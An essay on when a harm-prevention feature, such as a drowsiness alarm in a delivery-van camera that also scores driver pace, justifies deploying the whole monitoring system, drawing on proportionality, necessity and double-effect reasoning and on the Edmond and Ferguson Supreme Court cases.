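# When harm-prevention features justify deploying AI systems built mostly for other goals

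## Safety functions inside systems built for something else

Many AI systems prevent some harm and also serve other purposes. Cameras in delivery vans detect tired drivers and record how fast they work. Software that estimates a user's age keeps children away from some content and also lets a company open new products to adults. AI companies release powerful models so that defenders can find security holes, and sell the same models for general work. Companies often justify an entire system by citing the harm that one part prevents. Regulators, courts, trade unions and customers then have to decide whether that argument is sound and how much of the system it justifies.

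In a hypothetical case, a parcel company fits each of its vans with a driver-facing windscreen camera, called the "van camera" here. Its software estimates whether the driver's eyes are closed or turned away from the road, and sounds an alarm after two seconds. The device also logs the van's position and whether the engine is running. It uses these logs to compute idle minutes and stops per hour, and sends managers a weekly score for every driver. The company tells drivers in a letter that it installed the cameras to prevent crashes.

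Driver-facing cameras have become a standard part of many fleets' safety programmes, according to Klepper's (2026) legal column for truckers, *It’s about safety, not a peep show*. Samsara, which makes such cameras, advertises fewer accidents, better driver productivity and higher profitability in the same sentence.

In its letter, the company gives a *safety rationale*, the claim that a system should be deployed because it prevents harm. A *safety function* is the part of a system that prevents, detects or reduces a named harm. The van camera's safety function is its alarm, and the named harm is crashes caused by drowsiness or distraction. Idle-time and pace scoring are *other functions*, a term for everything else a system does, whether or not anyone objects to it. A *bundle* is a safety function and other functions that a company deploys together as one system.

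These terms classify what a system does, and the same sensor can serve both kinds of function. The van's position log serves a safety function when it guides an ambulance to a crash and another function when it counts stops. The label "other" doesn't imply that a function is harmless or harmful. Pace scoring might have no effect on crashes, or it might push drivers to hurry and so reduce the alarm's benefit. Critics of Amazon's delivery operation suspect something like this second effect. Rosenblum (2026), in the opinion piece *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, describes the cameras in the vans as part of a system of labour discipline that keeps work at "breakneck speed".

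### Four kinds of bundle

Safety functions and other functions end up in one system for different reasons, and the reason affects what a safety rationale is worth.

- By-product: a company buys route-planning software to save fuel, and its vans crash less because they drive fewer miles.
- Shared equipment: a wristband needs a location signal both to send help to an injured worker and to show managers where everyone is.
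- Added for acceptance: a company that wants pace scores adds a drowsiness alarm because the drivers' union would refuse a camera without one.
- Pretext: a company tells its drivers that the cameras are there to prevent crashes, though managers chose them for the idle-time reports and gave crashes no thought.

Real products rarely fit just one category on this list. Amazon's smart glasses for delivery drivers are close to the by-product case. Drivers can scan packages, follow walking directions and photograph a delivery without a phone, which Amazon argues reduces how often they look back and forth between phone, package and surroundings. Removing the phone both saves time and eliminates a distraction, and Fortune (2025) reported safety and efficiency as joint aims. But the glasses also display hazards, which is a separate safety function.

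Employers increasingly use wearables both to manage the workforce and to protect it, according to *Smart digital systems for improving worker safety and health* (Hess, Skoczylas and colleagues, 2024), a study for the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. The devices usually report location, which can cut the time it takes to respond to an accident. Deployers have a legitimate reason to use one device for both purposes, since buying a second would be wasteful. That reason justifies sharing the hardware, but not every use of the data. The van camera's alarm, for example, needs the lens but would work just as well if nobody computed a weekly score.

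A safety feature added to win acceptance for a system still has a real safety function, and the deployer may even be open about why it is there. SureCam, a camera vendor, says that delivery drivers often start out sceptical of monitoring, and that the most effective fleets respond by presenting the cameras as protection for drivers. This can be honest, because footage can clear a driver wrongly blamed for a crash. But a company that added an alarm only to get a union's agreement may have little reason of its own to maintain it afterwards.

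A stated reason is a pretext if it did not in fact drive the decision. Having a second, commercial reason is not enough, since most business decisions have several. This makes pretext hard to show from documents. Intenseye's software, for example, analyses footage from a site's existing security cameras for hazards. In its data policy, the company advises customers that they may need to add "ensuring occupational health and safety", or another statement they think appropriate, to their declared purposes for the cameras. Ballot Jones, in *Monitoring Employees’ Workplace Performance through AI Workplace Health, Safety and Wellbeing Tools*, a report from the University of Melbourne, reads this as using health and safety to justify broader surveillance. But a customer that installed cameras to prevent theft and now also uses them to spot hazards has a new purpose and ought to declare it. The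 advice is consistent with both an honest update and a pretext, and only the customer's actual reasons would show which it is.

A safety function can also work perfectly well under a pretext. Managers who never thought about crashes may still prevent some.

### Dual use and false advertising

Two better-known problems look similar but call for different remedies. The first is *dual-use technology*, a capability that can help or harm depending on who uses it and for what. For example, a defender can use software that finds security flaws to repair a program, while an intruder can use it to break in. The difficulty is keeping the capability from people who would misuse it. With the van camera, the same company runs the alarm and the pace score on the same drivers during the same shift, and both work as the company intends, so an objection to the bundle does not depend on anybody misusing it.

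The terms are sometimes confused. HRD's *Bossware or safety net*, an article for human-resources managers, uses "dual-use" for the temptation to use safety footage for performance reviews and discipline. That is closer to function creep, the spread of a system or its data to uses beyond those that justified it. One product can also involve both dual use and bundling. If a company sells a flaw-finding AI model for general work and defends its release by citing the flaws it will help defenders fix, the model is a dual-use technology and the release is a bundle.

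False safety advertising is the claim that a product prevents a harm when it does not. (Safetywashing, which presents a gain in an AI model's general capability as a gain in safety, is a related practice.) Testing the product can expose a false claim, but it can't resolve the objection to a bundle, because a driver whose alarm works as promised can still ask why it has to come with a pace score. The two problems can coincide. Ballot Jones notes that nobody has comprehensively established the effectiveness of at least some workplace health and safety tools. If the van camera's alarm turned out to be useless, its safety rationale would fail without any need to consider the bundle.

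### Who makes the claim, and what it earns

Vendors give safety rationales to customers and regulators, while deployers, the organisations that use a system, give them to workers and the public. The emphasis changes with the audience. A Samsara executive told the trade magazine FleetOwner that the company's goal is to help fleets prevent accidents, while the company's marketing adds productivity and profit. The statements are compatible, but someone who heard only the first would not know that the system combines safety with other aims that also need evaluating. An Amazon spokesperson went further, telling Fortune (2023) that the technology in the company's vans keeps drivers and communities safe, that collisions had fallen 35% since the company began using the cameras, and that "claims that these cameras are intended for anything else are incorrect".

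An *evaluator* is anyone who must judge such a claim: a regulator, an auditor, a court, a customer, an outside researcher, or a works council (the elected body that represents employees in countries such as Germany). What a company gains by persuading an evaluator varies a good deal.

A safety function may gain the whole device an exemption. US rules keep antennas and similar devices out of the part of a truck's windscreen that the wipers sweep. "Vehicle safety technology" is exempt from that limit and may reach 8.5 inches down into the swept area, provided it stays out of the driver's sight lines. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, widened both the permitted area and the definition in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2022). The definition already included a "performance or behavior management system". The agency added driver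 cameras and GPS, and stated that any device incorporating GPS counts. "Performance" may well mean driving performance here, but on this wording a device like the van camera qualifies as a whole, including its pace scores. The exemption was still in force in August 2026, according to *Glazing in specified openings* in the eCFR, the online federal code.

The EU allows some uses of otherwise banned AI systems for safety reasons, but only under strict conditions. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. Safety covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property against theft. The employer must have an explicit need and must consider whether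 a less intrusive measure would work. The exception also applies only to the safety function. For example, an employer may measure lack of concentration in people who work with dangerous machines, but may not then use the data to assess their performance. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

Some systems that combine several functions do not fit neatly into the EU AI Act's categories. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so its ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools does not cover a system that detects drowsy drivers to prevent accidents. The deployer therefore does not need the safety exception or have to meet its conditions, although data protection law still applies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is unclear whether the ban covers a system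 that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also detects mood.

A safety function can earn a system goodwill, which is a less formal but perhaps more valuable benefit. In 2023, Fortune quoted a driver who said that pretty much everyone at Amazon hates the cameras, but added that they had to remember it was just for safety. Ballot Jones argues that safety monitoring is risky because many people readily accept it as responsible, and employers can easily use the data for other purposes. Safety functions can also save money. Samsara reports that one customer, ITF Group, cut its accident rate by 30%, which helped lower its insurance premiums by $4,500 per truck per year.

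### Why the evaluator usually knows less

The deployer holds the footage, the crash records and the settings, and it knows why it bought the system. An evaluator mostly sees what the deployer chooses to show. To check Amazon's 35% figure, an outsider would need Amazon's records of collisions and miles driven before and after the cameras were installed, and of anything else that changed, such as routes, training or vehicles.

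Sometimes evaluators do not know which functions a system has, so they cannot weigh them all. In a 2025 Quebec arbitration case described by HRD, the bus company Coach Canada recorded drivers with Samsara's technology without telling them or their union that the system was also extensively tracking biometric data. In other cases, people know that a function exists but not how it works. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* that managers reprimand Domino's drivers whose trips score below 85 on a scale of 1 to 100, and that drivers say nobody explains the scores transparently. Amazon would not tell a journalist how long it keeps the images from its drivers' glasses, though it says it uses the data only to improve delivery, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out*.

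Outsiders have to infer a safety device's other uses from its marketing. Ballot Jones compares two smart caps for construction sites. Wenco sells its SmartCap to detect fatigue from brain activity, and WakeCap sells its cap to track workforce activity and collect "profit-impacting" data. If WakeCap can generate such data, she reasons, Wenco probably can too. This inference is plausible for location, which both caps collect, but weaker for everything else because the sensors differ. Only Wenco and its customers could say whether any customer uses the cap that way.

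Regulators are in a better position than drivers, but they too depend on what others send them. When FMCSA granted its earlier windscreen exemptions, it invited evidence that trucks with the devices were falling short of the required level of safety. It received none and took some reassurance from that lack of evidence. But the fleets using the devices and the vendors selling them were the most likely to have such evidence, and the camera vendors Samsara, Netradyne and Lytx were among the 17 parties that commented on the 2022 rule. An association of independent truckers objected that some technologies in the rule's definition, including speed management, raised the risk of crashes or needed more research. The agency answered that it had no data to support this. The rule only permitted voluntary installation, and the agency knew of no crash since 2009 that anyone had attributed to where a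 device sat on the windscreen. That is decent evidence about obstructed views, but it doesn't show whether a performance management system prevents crashes, as the label "safety technology" suggests.

Outsiders sometimes know more than the deployer. An insurer with claims from hundreds of fleets may know more about what cameras do than any single fleet. A deployer can also be ignorant of the most important fact about its own system, which is what the safety feature does by itself. If the parcel company switched on the alarm and the pace scores on the same day, it has never seen its vans run with only one of them. Published figures offer it little help because, according to an EU-OSHA abstract reposted by Certifico, data on monitoring at work seldom distinguish safety monitoring from performance monitoring.

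## The argument from harm prevention, premise by premise

A safety rationale is often a single sentence, such as "we installed the cameras to prevent crashes". To get from that sentence to the conclusion that a company may deploy a whole bundle, its defender needs five premises:

1. The system prevents a real harm.
2. Without the other functions, people could not have that benefit, or would have much less of it.
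3. The benefit outweighs the harms of the whole bundle.
4. No less harmful means would do.
5. The deployer will use the system as promised.

If all five premises are true, the company may deploy the bundle. If one is false, a narrower conclusion often still holds, such as that the company may run the alarm without the pace scores.

Philosophers have worked out much of this reasoning for killing in self-defence and war, where they separate two tests. Proportionality weighs an act's good effects against its bad ones, while necessity compares the act with other ways of reaching the same goal. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, Jeff McMahan imagines soldiers who must stop an enemy from killing 1,000 of their comrades. They can use a weapon that causes an injury that soon heals or one that causes lifelong pain. The crueller weapon is proportionate, since 1,000 lives outweigh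 one man's pain, but it is unnecessary because the other would also stop him. In the argument for a bundle, premise 3 is a proportionality test. Premises 2 and 4 are necessity tests, one about the parts of the system and the other about means outside it. McMahan notes that Canadian courts use a similar structure for laws that limit constitutional rights. Such a law must have a pressing objective, be rationally connected to it, impair rights as little as possible, and do no more harm than good.

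A camera does far less harm than a bomb, and Miller argues in *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* that just war principles do not transfer very well even to intelligence work. Macnish (2015), in *An Eye for an Eye*, nonetheless applies proportionality to surveillance. He argues that a more modest benefit can outweigh a smaller harm, but someone still has to weigh the two.

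### Where each premise is weakest

Drowsy driving is a real harm, but premise 1 is open to doubt because the system may not reduce it. Drivers may ignore an alarm that sounds too often, and if pace scores make them hurry, the bundle could cause as many crashes as it prevents. The company can reply that it had to decide before it could know whether the system would work. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, distinguishes an objective test, based on what an act actually brings about, from a subjective one, based on the likely effects given the evidence at the time. By the subjective test, a company may install an alarm that later proves ineffective, but it can't keep relying on its early expectations once the crash records come in. If premise 1 fails, so does the safety rationale, and a company that still wants the camera for managing its drivers would have to defend it as a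 management tool.

Premise 2 concerns *separability*, the degree to which the safety function would still work without the other functions. The van camera's alarm looks highly separable from the weekly score. The company might answer that the score makes the alarm more effective, since drivers may take more care to rest if they know that managers count their alarms. That would justify counting alarms, but not idle minutes or stops per hour. If premise 2 fails, the argument still supports the alarm, but the pace score needs a separate justification.

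A deployer can make almost any bundle pass premise 3 by counting everything good about it. Hurka objects to counting this way in war. A war might lift the world economy out of recession, but that gain can't help to justify the killing, because only goods that belong to the war's just cause count. Macnish applies this limit to surveillance. On his approach, the fuel that the van camera saves would not count towards its safety justification.

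The limit is less compelling for cameras than for bombs, since employers routinely ask people to put up with dull and tiring work for economic reasons. Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, argues against restricting the goods at all. A simpler reason to leave fuel out is that a company counting fuel and productivity is making a general cost-benefit case rather than a safety case. It should say so, because evaluators would then ask who gets the productivity gains. Hurka does count some extra goods once a sufficient cause exists. Disarming a country might not justify starting a war, but it counts in the war's favour once that country has invaded a neighbour. Footage that clears a wrongly blamed driver may be a benefit of this kind. It seems too small to justify filming drivers all day, but it adds to the case if preventing crashes already justifies the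 filming.

In weighing the harms, Thomsen separates the effects of the watching itself, of the information it produces, and of people's responses to it. For the van camera, these might be the discomfort of being filmed for a whole shift, a stored score that a future manager may find, and reprimands or hurried driving. These effects have no common unit, but that does not make every judgement about them arbitrary. Macnish describes how Poole council in England followed a family for two weeks in 2008, noting which lights were on in the house, because it suspected them of lying about where they lived to get a school place. Critics called this disproportionate. Macnish thinks the same surveillance would almost certainly have been proportionate if the council had reasonably suspected a major terrorist attack. If the van camera's harms exceed its safety benefit, that benefit cannot justify the bundle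 as it stands, though a smaller bundle might be justified.

Critics of premise 4 can always propose a gentler alternative, such as shorter shifts, later delivery windows, or sensors that watch the lane markings instead of the driver's face. Michael Walzer saw the same problem with the rule that war must be a last resort, since there is always another diplomatic note to send. Hurka responds by judging each alternative as one judges war itself, by the good it may do, its chance of success, and the harm if it fails. He points out in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) that failed diplomacy can give an aggressor time to arm. Similarly, people could die during a year spent on lane sensors that miss drowsy drivers.

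However, the company can't reject an alternative merely because it costs more. Walzer argues that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* endorses his argument. Critics can't change the goal either, so they can't object under premise 4 that the camera budget would save more lives if the company spent it on malaria nets. If a gentler way of preventing crashes exists, the goal still stands, but the company should use the gentler way.

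Premise 5 is a prediction. The company's letter to its drivers took little effort to write, and a software update could add a new score to cameras already in the vans. A defender can reply that almost any safety equipment has other uses, and that a rule against everything open to misuse would leave drivers without alarms. How much the risk of misuse matters depends on how likely a breach is and how much harm it would do, and an evaluator can weigh both under premise 3. A one-in-three chance that managers will use the footage for discipline adds roughly a third of that harm to the bundle's total. If the total is then too high, the company may still earn a narrower permission by giving up the ability to break its promise, for example by choosing a device that analyses images on board and deletes them at once.

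### Comparing the bundle with nothing

The most common error in safety rationales is to compare the whole bundle with no system at all when the safety function was available on its own. Suppose crashes fall after the parcel company fits its cameras, and the company cites the fall to defend the entire system. Its *baseline*, the alternative with which it compares the system, is a van with no camera. That comparison can show that the bundle is better than nothing, but not what the pace score contributed. Measuring that contribution requires a different baseline, a van with only the alarm. The difference between that van and one with the full system is the pace score's *increment*, meaning what changes when one function is added to a system that already has the rest. If the alarm alone would have prevented just as many crashes, the pace score's increment of safety is zero, and there is no safety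 benefit to weigh against its harms.

Comparing a system with nothing is a legitimate step, which makes the error tempting. McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* treats that comparison as part of proportionality, and comparison with other means of defence as part of necessity. He has since concluded that no single formula gives the right baseline for proportionality in every case. A company that has compared its bundle with an empty windscreen has made part of the assessment that premise 3 requires, but none of what premises 2 and 4 require.

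Macnish shows that an act can be proportionate without being necessary. In the example, a superstitious attacker is trying to kill someone who knows that saying "abracadabra" three times would make him stop. Killing the attacker would be proportionate, since it is one life against another, but unnecessary. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka asks whether the "additional benefits" of war over its alternatives justify its additional harms, and a defender of the bundle needs to make the same kind of comparison. Thomsen goes further and concludes that a theory of justified surveillance needs only a necessity condition, with proportionality as a coarse filter applied first. That seems workable as long as doing nothing is among the alternatives. Otherwise the least harmful way of achieving a trivial goal would always meet the necessity condition.

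Critics can make the opposite mistake by comparing the bundle with an ideal alarm that no vendor sells and no fleet could afford. Whether a company could have used the alarm alone is a factual question, and the answer depends on whether it could have switched the scores off in a menu or would have had to commission a new product.

### When other functions pay for the safety function

The best defence of bundling is that no one would have bought the alarm on its own, even though it would work without the score. Any one van rarely crashes, and other road users suffer part of the harm when it does, so a fleet owner may not think the alarm is worth its price. Idle-time reports, by contrast, save fuel every week. If those savings persuade the owner to buy the camera, the drivers get an alarm they would otherwise lack. Vendors can make the same argument about development, because sales to fleets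 that want productivity data may pay for research that no alarm-only product could have supported.

If this is true, the alarm was never available on its own, so it is correct after all to compare deploying the bundle with deploying nothing. Several kinds of evidence would help show whether the claim is true.

The alarm can save money by itself. Samsara's customer ITF Group, for example, paid lower insurance premiums after its accident rate fell. If such savings exceed the price of a camera, crash prevention pays for itself without a subsidy from pace scores. This is a vendor's account of a single customer and doesn't isolate the alarm's effect, but it is some evidence against the idea that nobody would pay for safety alone.

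Sales records would be better evidence. The defence is strong if a vendor offered an alarm-only version at a fair price and fleets declined it, but the claim that nobody would buy one is a guess if no vendor ever offered it. Where scoring is optional, an evaluator can count the customers who turn it off and keep paying.

The defence also covers only the features needed to fund the safety function. If fuel savings from idle-time reports already pay for the camera, a stops-per-hour score adds profit but no safety. The deployer also has to rule out other sources of money, such as an insurer's discount, a public subsidy or a few more pence on each parcel.

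Even with good evidence, it matters whether a company can't afford the alarm alone or won't pay for it. A small courier firm with thin margins may be unable to, while a large one may refuse and then announce that the choice is between the bundle and nothing. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, argues that what someone may do depends on the options he has, and that refusing the better options does not make the best remaining one permissible. So a large company that can afford the alarm alone can't justify the pace score to its drivers by citing its own unwillingness to buy the alarm without it.

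A regulator is in a different position because it did not cause the company's refusal. It may reasonably approve the bundle to prevent the crashes if it has no power to order alarms, but if it can require the alarm alone, it should consider doing so. A regulator that always approves such bundles also teaches companies that refusing gets them approved.

### Whether motive matters

None of the five premises is about the company's reason for installing the cameras. Some writers think an evaluator should consider that reason. Macnish, in *Justifying Surveillance*, lists right intention among eight conditions for acceptable surveillance, alongside necessity and proportionality.

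The main philosophical support for such a condition is the *doctrine of double effect*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though they may not cause the same harm as a means to the same good. One traditional version sets four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
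- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is serious enough to warrant allowing the bad one.

The usual illustration is two bomber pilots in a just war. One destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will also kill children in the hospital next door. The other drops the same bombs to kill the children and so terrify the enemy into surrender. The doctrine permits only the first bombing. Plausible versions also require people to minimize the harm they foresee, so not intending it is never a complete defence.

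Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that a person's intention affects how far they are to blame for an act, but not whether they may do it. If a pilot asks whether he may bomb the factory, she thought it would be absurd to tell him that it depends on what intention he finds by "looking inward." She also imagined Alfred, who buys what he thinks is poison to kill his dying wife, when it is actually the only cure for her illness. In Thomson's view, he may give it to her, although he would be gravely at fault for his reason.

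In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), T. M. Scanlon explains why people might still think that intention determines whether an act is permissible. They confuse judging the act with judging the reasoning behind it. If someone breaks a promise in order to make money, his greed is a flaw in how he decided, but the act is wrong because he promised. Likewise, terror bombing is wrong because frightening civilians does not justify killing them, whatever the pilot intends.

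McMahan thinks such criticism has probably made double effect a minority position among moral philosophers. He still defends the relevance of intention, arguing that a pilot who already plans to bomb in order to cause terror can sensibly ask whether he may do it for that reason, and that the answer is no. FitzPatrick (2003) argues in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* that Thomson's objection rests on a misunderstanding. His formulation of double effect distinguishes types of act from particular acts, and it does not make permissibility depend on facts about an individual's character.

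Suppose two depots install identical van cameras, with the same alarm, pace scores and data rules. Crashes fall by the same amount at both, and the drivers suffer equal stress. The first manager installed the cameras to prevent crashes and regrets the stress. The second wanted to make slow drivers miserable enough to resign. Under double effect, the first installation may be permissible but the second is not, because the second manager uses the drivers' misery as a means of getting them to resign. For Thomson and Scanlon, either both installations are permissible or neither is, although the second manager is a worse person.

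Their view fits what a drowsy driver at the second depot needs. Scanlon, following Thomson, thinks that a dying patient in pain should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions. By the same reasoning, the driver should not have to wait for a kinder manager. A regulator could approve both installations even on McMahan's view. He argues that a commander may send a skilled pilot who has a terrorist's motive if the only alternative is a well-meaning pilot who would probably miss, because the mission's success matters more than the pilot's motive.

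Most companies resemble neither manager. A company that wants more parcels delivered per hour intends faster work and only foresees the stress. Under double effect, a commercial motive is not wrongful in itself. McMahan discusses a rescuer who saves a man's life only so that his heir, her political rival, won't inherit money for a campaign. Her reason is unattractive but not wrongful. So even if intention matters, a company's profit motive for buying the van camera does not show that installing it was wrong.

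It can also be hard to say what a company intends. If a pace score works by making slow drivers anxious, their anxiety might be a side effect or part of the method. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and have not settled it. Warren Quinn suggested looking instead at whether the harm comes from deliberately involving people in something because their involvement serves one's purpose. Pace scoring arguably does this to drivers at both depots, whatever their managers feel, so on Quinn's version it would need a larger benefit to justify it. Joshua Knobe's research, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, also found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. An evaluator who already dislikes pace scoring may therefore conclude too easily that the company meant to cause stress.

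The cameras in the example are identical only by stipulation, and real ones would soon diverge. The second manager has little reason to repair a broken alarm while the scores still work, and good reason to accept a vendor's offer of a harsher score. Scanlon allows for this. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, a review of Scanlon's book *Moral Dimensions* (2008), explains that intentions have "predictive significance" for Scanlon because they affect what is likely to happen next. For an evaluator, motive is therefore evidence about premise 5, but it becomes less useful as better evidence arrives. After three years, the maintenance records are a better guide than the original manager's reasons, and that manager may have left. Motive also matters less where the contract or the design of the device leaves managers no choice.

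Lillehammer doubts that intention is only ever relevant in such indirect ways. If someone tells a man's friends about his embarrassing failure purely to humiliate him, that aim is part of what the act is and is enough to explain why it is wrong. A manager who pins the week's lowest scores to the depot wall to shame the drivers may be doing something similar. This seems a real exception to Thomson's view, but a narrow one, because buying a camera is rarely an act of humiliation.

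### Who bears the harm, and what consent changes

A total of benefits and harms doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. McMahan writes that the least controversial case is one where harming a person is necessary to spare that same person a greater harm. Harming an innocent person to protect others is harder to justify, and on the common view the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm inflicted.

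The van camera involves both situations. A driver woken by the alarm has put up with being filmed, but the filming may have saved their life. Pedestrians and other motorists also benefit, without being watched. The pace score puts pressure on the same driver, but the company and its customers get the faster deliveries. An evaluator who adds up all the benefits and burdens may miss that drivers have good reason to accept the alarm and much less reason to accept the score.

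Drivers don't benefit equally either. One who works short day shifts and never nods off is filmed for as much of each shift as a night driver but gets much less protection. Macnish counts an uneven distribution of burdens among the harms of surveillance. A driver's conduct can also change what the company owes him. Someone whom managers have caught texting at the wheel has weaker grounds for objecting to closer monitoring. But most drivers have done nothing of the kind. For intentional intrusion on people who are not liable to it, Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) propose a separate concept of proportionality in *Out of Proportion*.

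Consent can remove the need for benefits to exceed harms by such a wide margin. McMahan treats free and rational consent as a separate justification, so a driver who agrees to the camera may waive an objection that the company would otherwise have to outweigh.

Whether the agreement counts depends on what the driver understood. Scanlon describes a man who tells a close friend his plans for an election campaign, unaware that she intends to run for the same post. She wrongs him by letting him continue, since he is telling her only because he assumes she is not a rival. Drivers who agreed to the van camera because of the company's letter are in the same position if the company really bought the camera for the idle-time reports and they would have refused had they known. Motive matters here too, though indirectly, because the wrong lies in taking advantage of their false belief. If the company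 had stated its commercial motive, drivers could have agreed to the same camera without being misled.

Freedom is a harder condition to meet. A driver who would lose the job by refusing has some choice if other employers don't use cameras, but very little if they all do. The company could learn more about whether drivers consented freely by offering them the alarm without the score at the same pay. If most drivers switched, their earlier signatures would show only that they had tolerated the score to keep their jobs. A union or works council can often bargain for that option when a single driver can't, although its agreement also covers members who opposed it. No driver can consent on behalf of a trainee who appears in the same footage.

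Without valid consent, the company may still be able to justify the alarm if it prevents substantially more harm than it imposes. To justify the pace score, the company would have to rely on the revenue defence or show that the score itself makes drivers safer.

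## How to tell what a system is mainly for

Philosophers disagree about whether a bad motive can make an otherwise acceptable act wrong, but evaluators often need to know a company's purpose anyway. It helps them predict whether the company will keep its promises, and some laws allow a system only if it serves a particular purpose. "Purpose" can mean at least four things:

- The designer's intention: the vendor's engineers built the van camera to wake drowsy drivers.
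- The deployer's reason: the parcel company's managers bought it for the idle-time reports.
- The stated purpose: the company's letter tells drivers that the cameras are there to prevent crashes.
- The main use: in a typical week, the alarm sounds twice in each van while the software scores 600 stops.

All four descriptions can be true of the same camera, and the differences between them can grow. After a fatal crash, the managers may start to care mostly about the alarm, even though the device and the letter haven't changed.

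The main use is the easiest of the four to measure, but it can mislead. A fire extinguisher may be used for one minute in ten years, but it is still for putting out fires. Safety functions often respond to rare events, so comparing the number of alarms with the number of scored stops will make almost any of them look minor. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. The van camera checks the driver's eyes many times a second, so measured by processing time it is mostly a safety device.

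A system's stated purpose is the easiest thing to change, and companies have a good reason to choose it carefully. *Surveillance Creep* (Farthing, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian poll in which 68% of workers found monitoring acceptable for health and safety, but only 44% for tracking productivity. A company therefore gains by citing crash prevention whether it is worried about crashes or wants to score how fast its workers go, so the stated purpose alone can't show which is true.

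### Drug checkpoints that also checked licences

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000). Between August and November 1998, Indianapolis police set up six roadblocks and stopped 1,161 vehicles. At each stop, an officer asked for a licence and registration and looked for signs of impairment while a drug-sniffing dog walked around the car. Police arrested 104 people, 55 for drug crimes and 49 for other offences.

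The Fourth Amendment requires searches and seizures to be reasonable. Stopping a car counts as a seizure, and police ordinarily need some reason to suspect the particular person they stop. The US Supreme Court had made an exception for sobriety checkpoints in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), and had suggested that roadblocks to check licences would also be lawful. Indianapolis argued that its roadblocks served both purposes, even if it was mainly looking for drugs.

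The Court rejected this by six votes to three. It reasoned that if a lawful secondary purpose were enough, police could set up checkpoints for virtually any purpose by adding a licence or sobriety check. So it asked what the programme was primarily for, and concluded that it was ordinary crime control. The Fourth Amendment restrains governments and does not apply to a parcel company's cameras, but the same concern does. If an alarm could justify everything attached to it, a company could justify any monitoring by adding one.

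The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two programmes by how directly each dealt with a danger on the road. The drunk drivers sought in *Sitz* were an immediate threat to other motorists. Catching drug dealers, the aim in Indianapolis, may make the streets safer too, but so does enforcing almost any criminal law, so a safety rationale that broad would not rule out any programme. Results alone would not have separated the two. In *Sitz*, police stopped 126 drivers for about 25 seconds each and arrested two (1.6%) for drunk driving, while in Indianapolis 4.2% of stopped motorists were arrested for offences unrelated to drugs.

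Chief Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, thought the city's purpose should not matter. Police could lawfully stop cars to check licences and sobriety, and nothing in the record suggested that the dog made the stops any longer, so it added almost no intrusion. He also pointed out that the city might have won by assigning a different purpose to the same roadblocks, even if it treated motorists exactly the same way.

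His first argument is good if the city would have run the roadblocks anyway. If not, the right comparison is with a driver who never had to stop, and the search for drugs accounts for the whole intrusion. Rehnquist thought it speculative to conclude that the city would not have run the roadblocks without the drug motive. The Court did not have to settle this, because the city had conceded that its primary purpose was finding drugs.

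The concession also made the evidence unusually easy to interpret. Lighted signs announced a "narcotics checkpoint", officers had instructions to tell drivers the same thing, and the police chief's directives had "drug checkpoint" in their title. A city that knew of the judgment could keep the same purpose and change the signs. The Court left open whether police could run a checkpoint mainly for licences or sobriety and look for drugs as a secondary aim.

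Some facts in the record would have been harder to relabel. The police generally ran the roadblocks in daylight and chose the sites partly by local crime statistics. Officers looking mainly for drunk drivers would more likely have worked at night, near bars or on roads with many crashes. An evaluator of the van camera could likewise check whether the company first installed cameras for its night shifts, where drowsiness is most dangerous, or at its slowest depots.

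The Court considered only the purpose of the programme as a whole and warned against probing the minds of individual officers. The same approach is sensible for companies, because neither one depot manager's spite nor one safety officer's sincerity establishes why the firm bought 3,000 cameras.

### Immediate and ultimate purposes

A deployer can also defend a function by describing what it hopes the function will eventually achieve. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court reviewed a public hospital's policy of testing some pregnant patients' urine for cocaine and giving positive results to the police. The hospital used the threat of arrest to push women into drug treatment and argued that its real purpose was to protect mothers and babies.

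The Court accepted that this may have been the ultimate goal, but held that the immediate purpose was to produce evidence for the police. Law enforcement always serves some wider social good, so courts would excuse nearly any search if they judged it by its ultimate purpose. The hospital's written policy supported the Court's reading. It covered the custody of samples, possible criminal charges and the logistics of arrest, but did not discuss medical care for mother or child beyond treatment for the mother's addiction.

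Justice Kennedy agreed with the result but not with this distinction, because he thought the Court had decided its earlier cases by looking at ultimate goals. He had a point, because an immediate purpose can be very narrow. For example, the immediate purpose of the van camera's alarm is to make a noise, which nobody values for its own sake. An evaluator has to look at least one step further to find any safety function.

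A more workable test is to trace the steps between a function and the harm it supposedly prevents, and ask who could interrupt them. A drowsiness alarm prevents a crash by waking the driver, who then keeps the van on the road. A pace score might also prevent crashes if faster deliveries raise profits and the company spends the profits on better brakes, but the company is free not to buy them. If managers want the brakes to count in the system's favor, they can commit the money in advance.

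### Two questions about mixed motives

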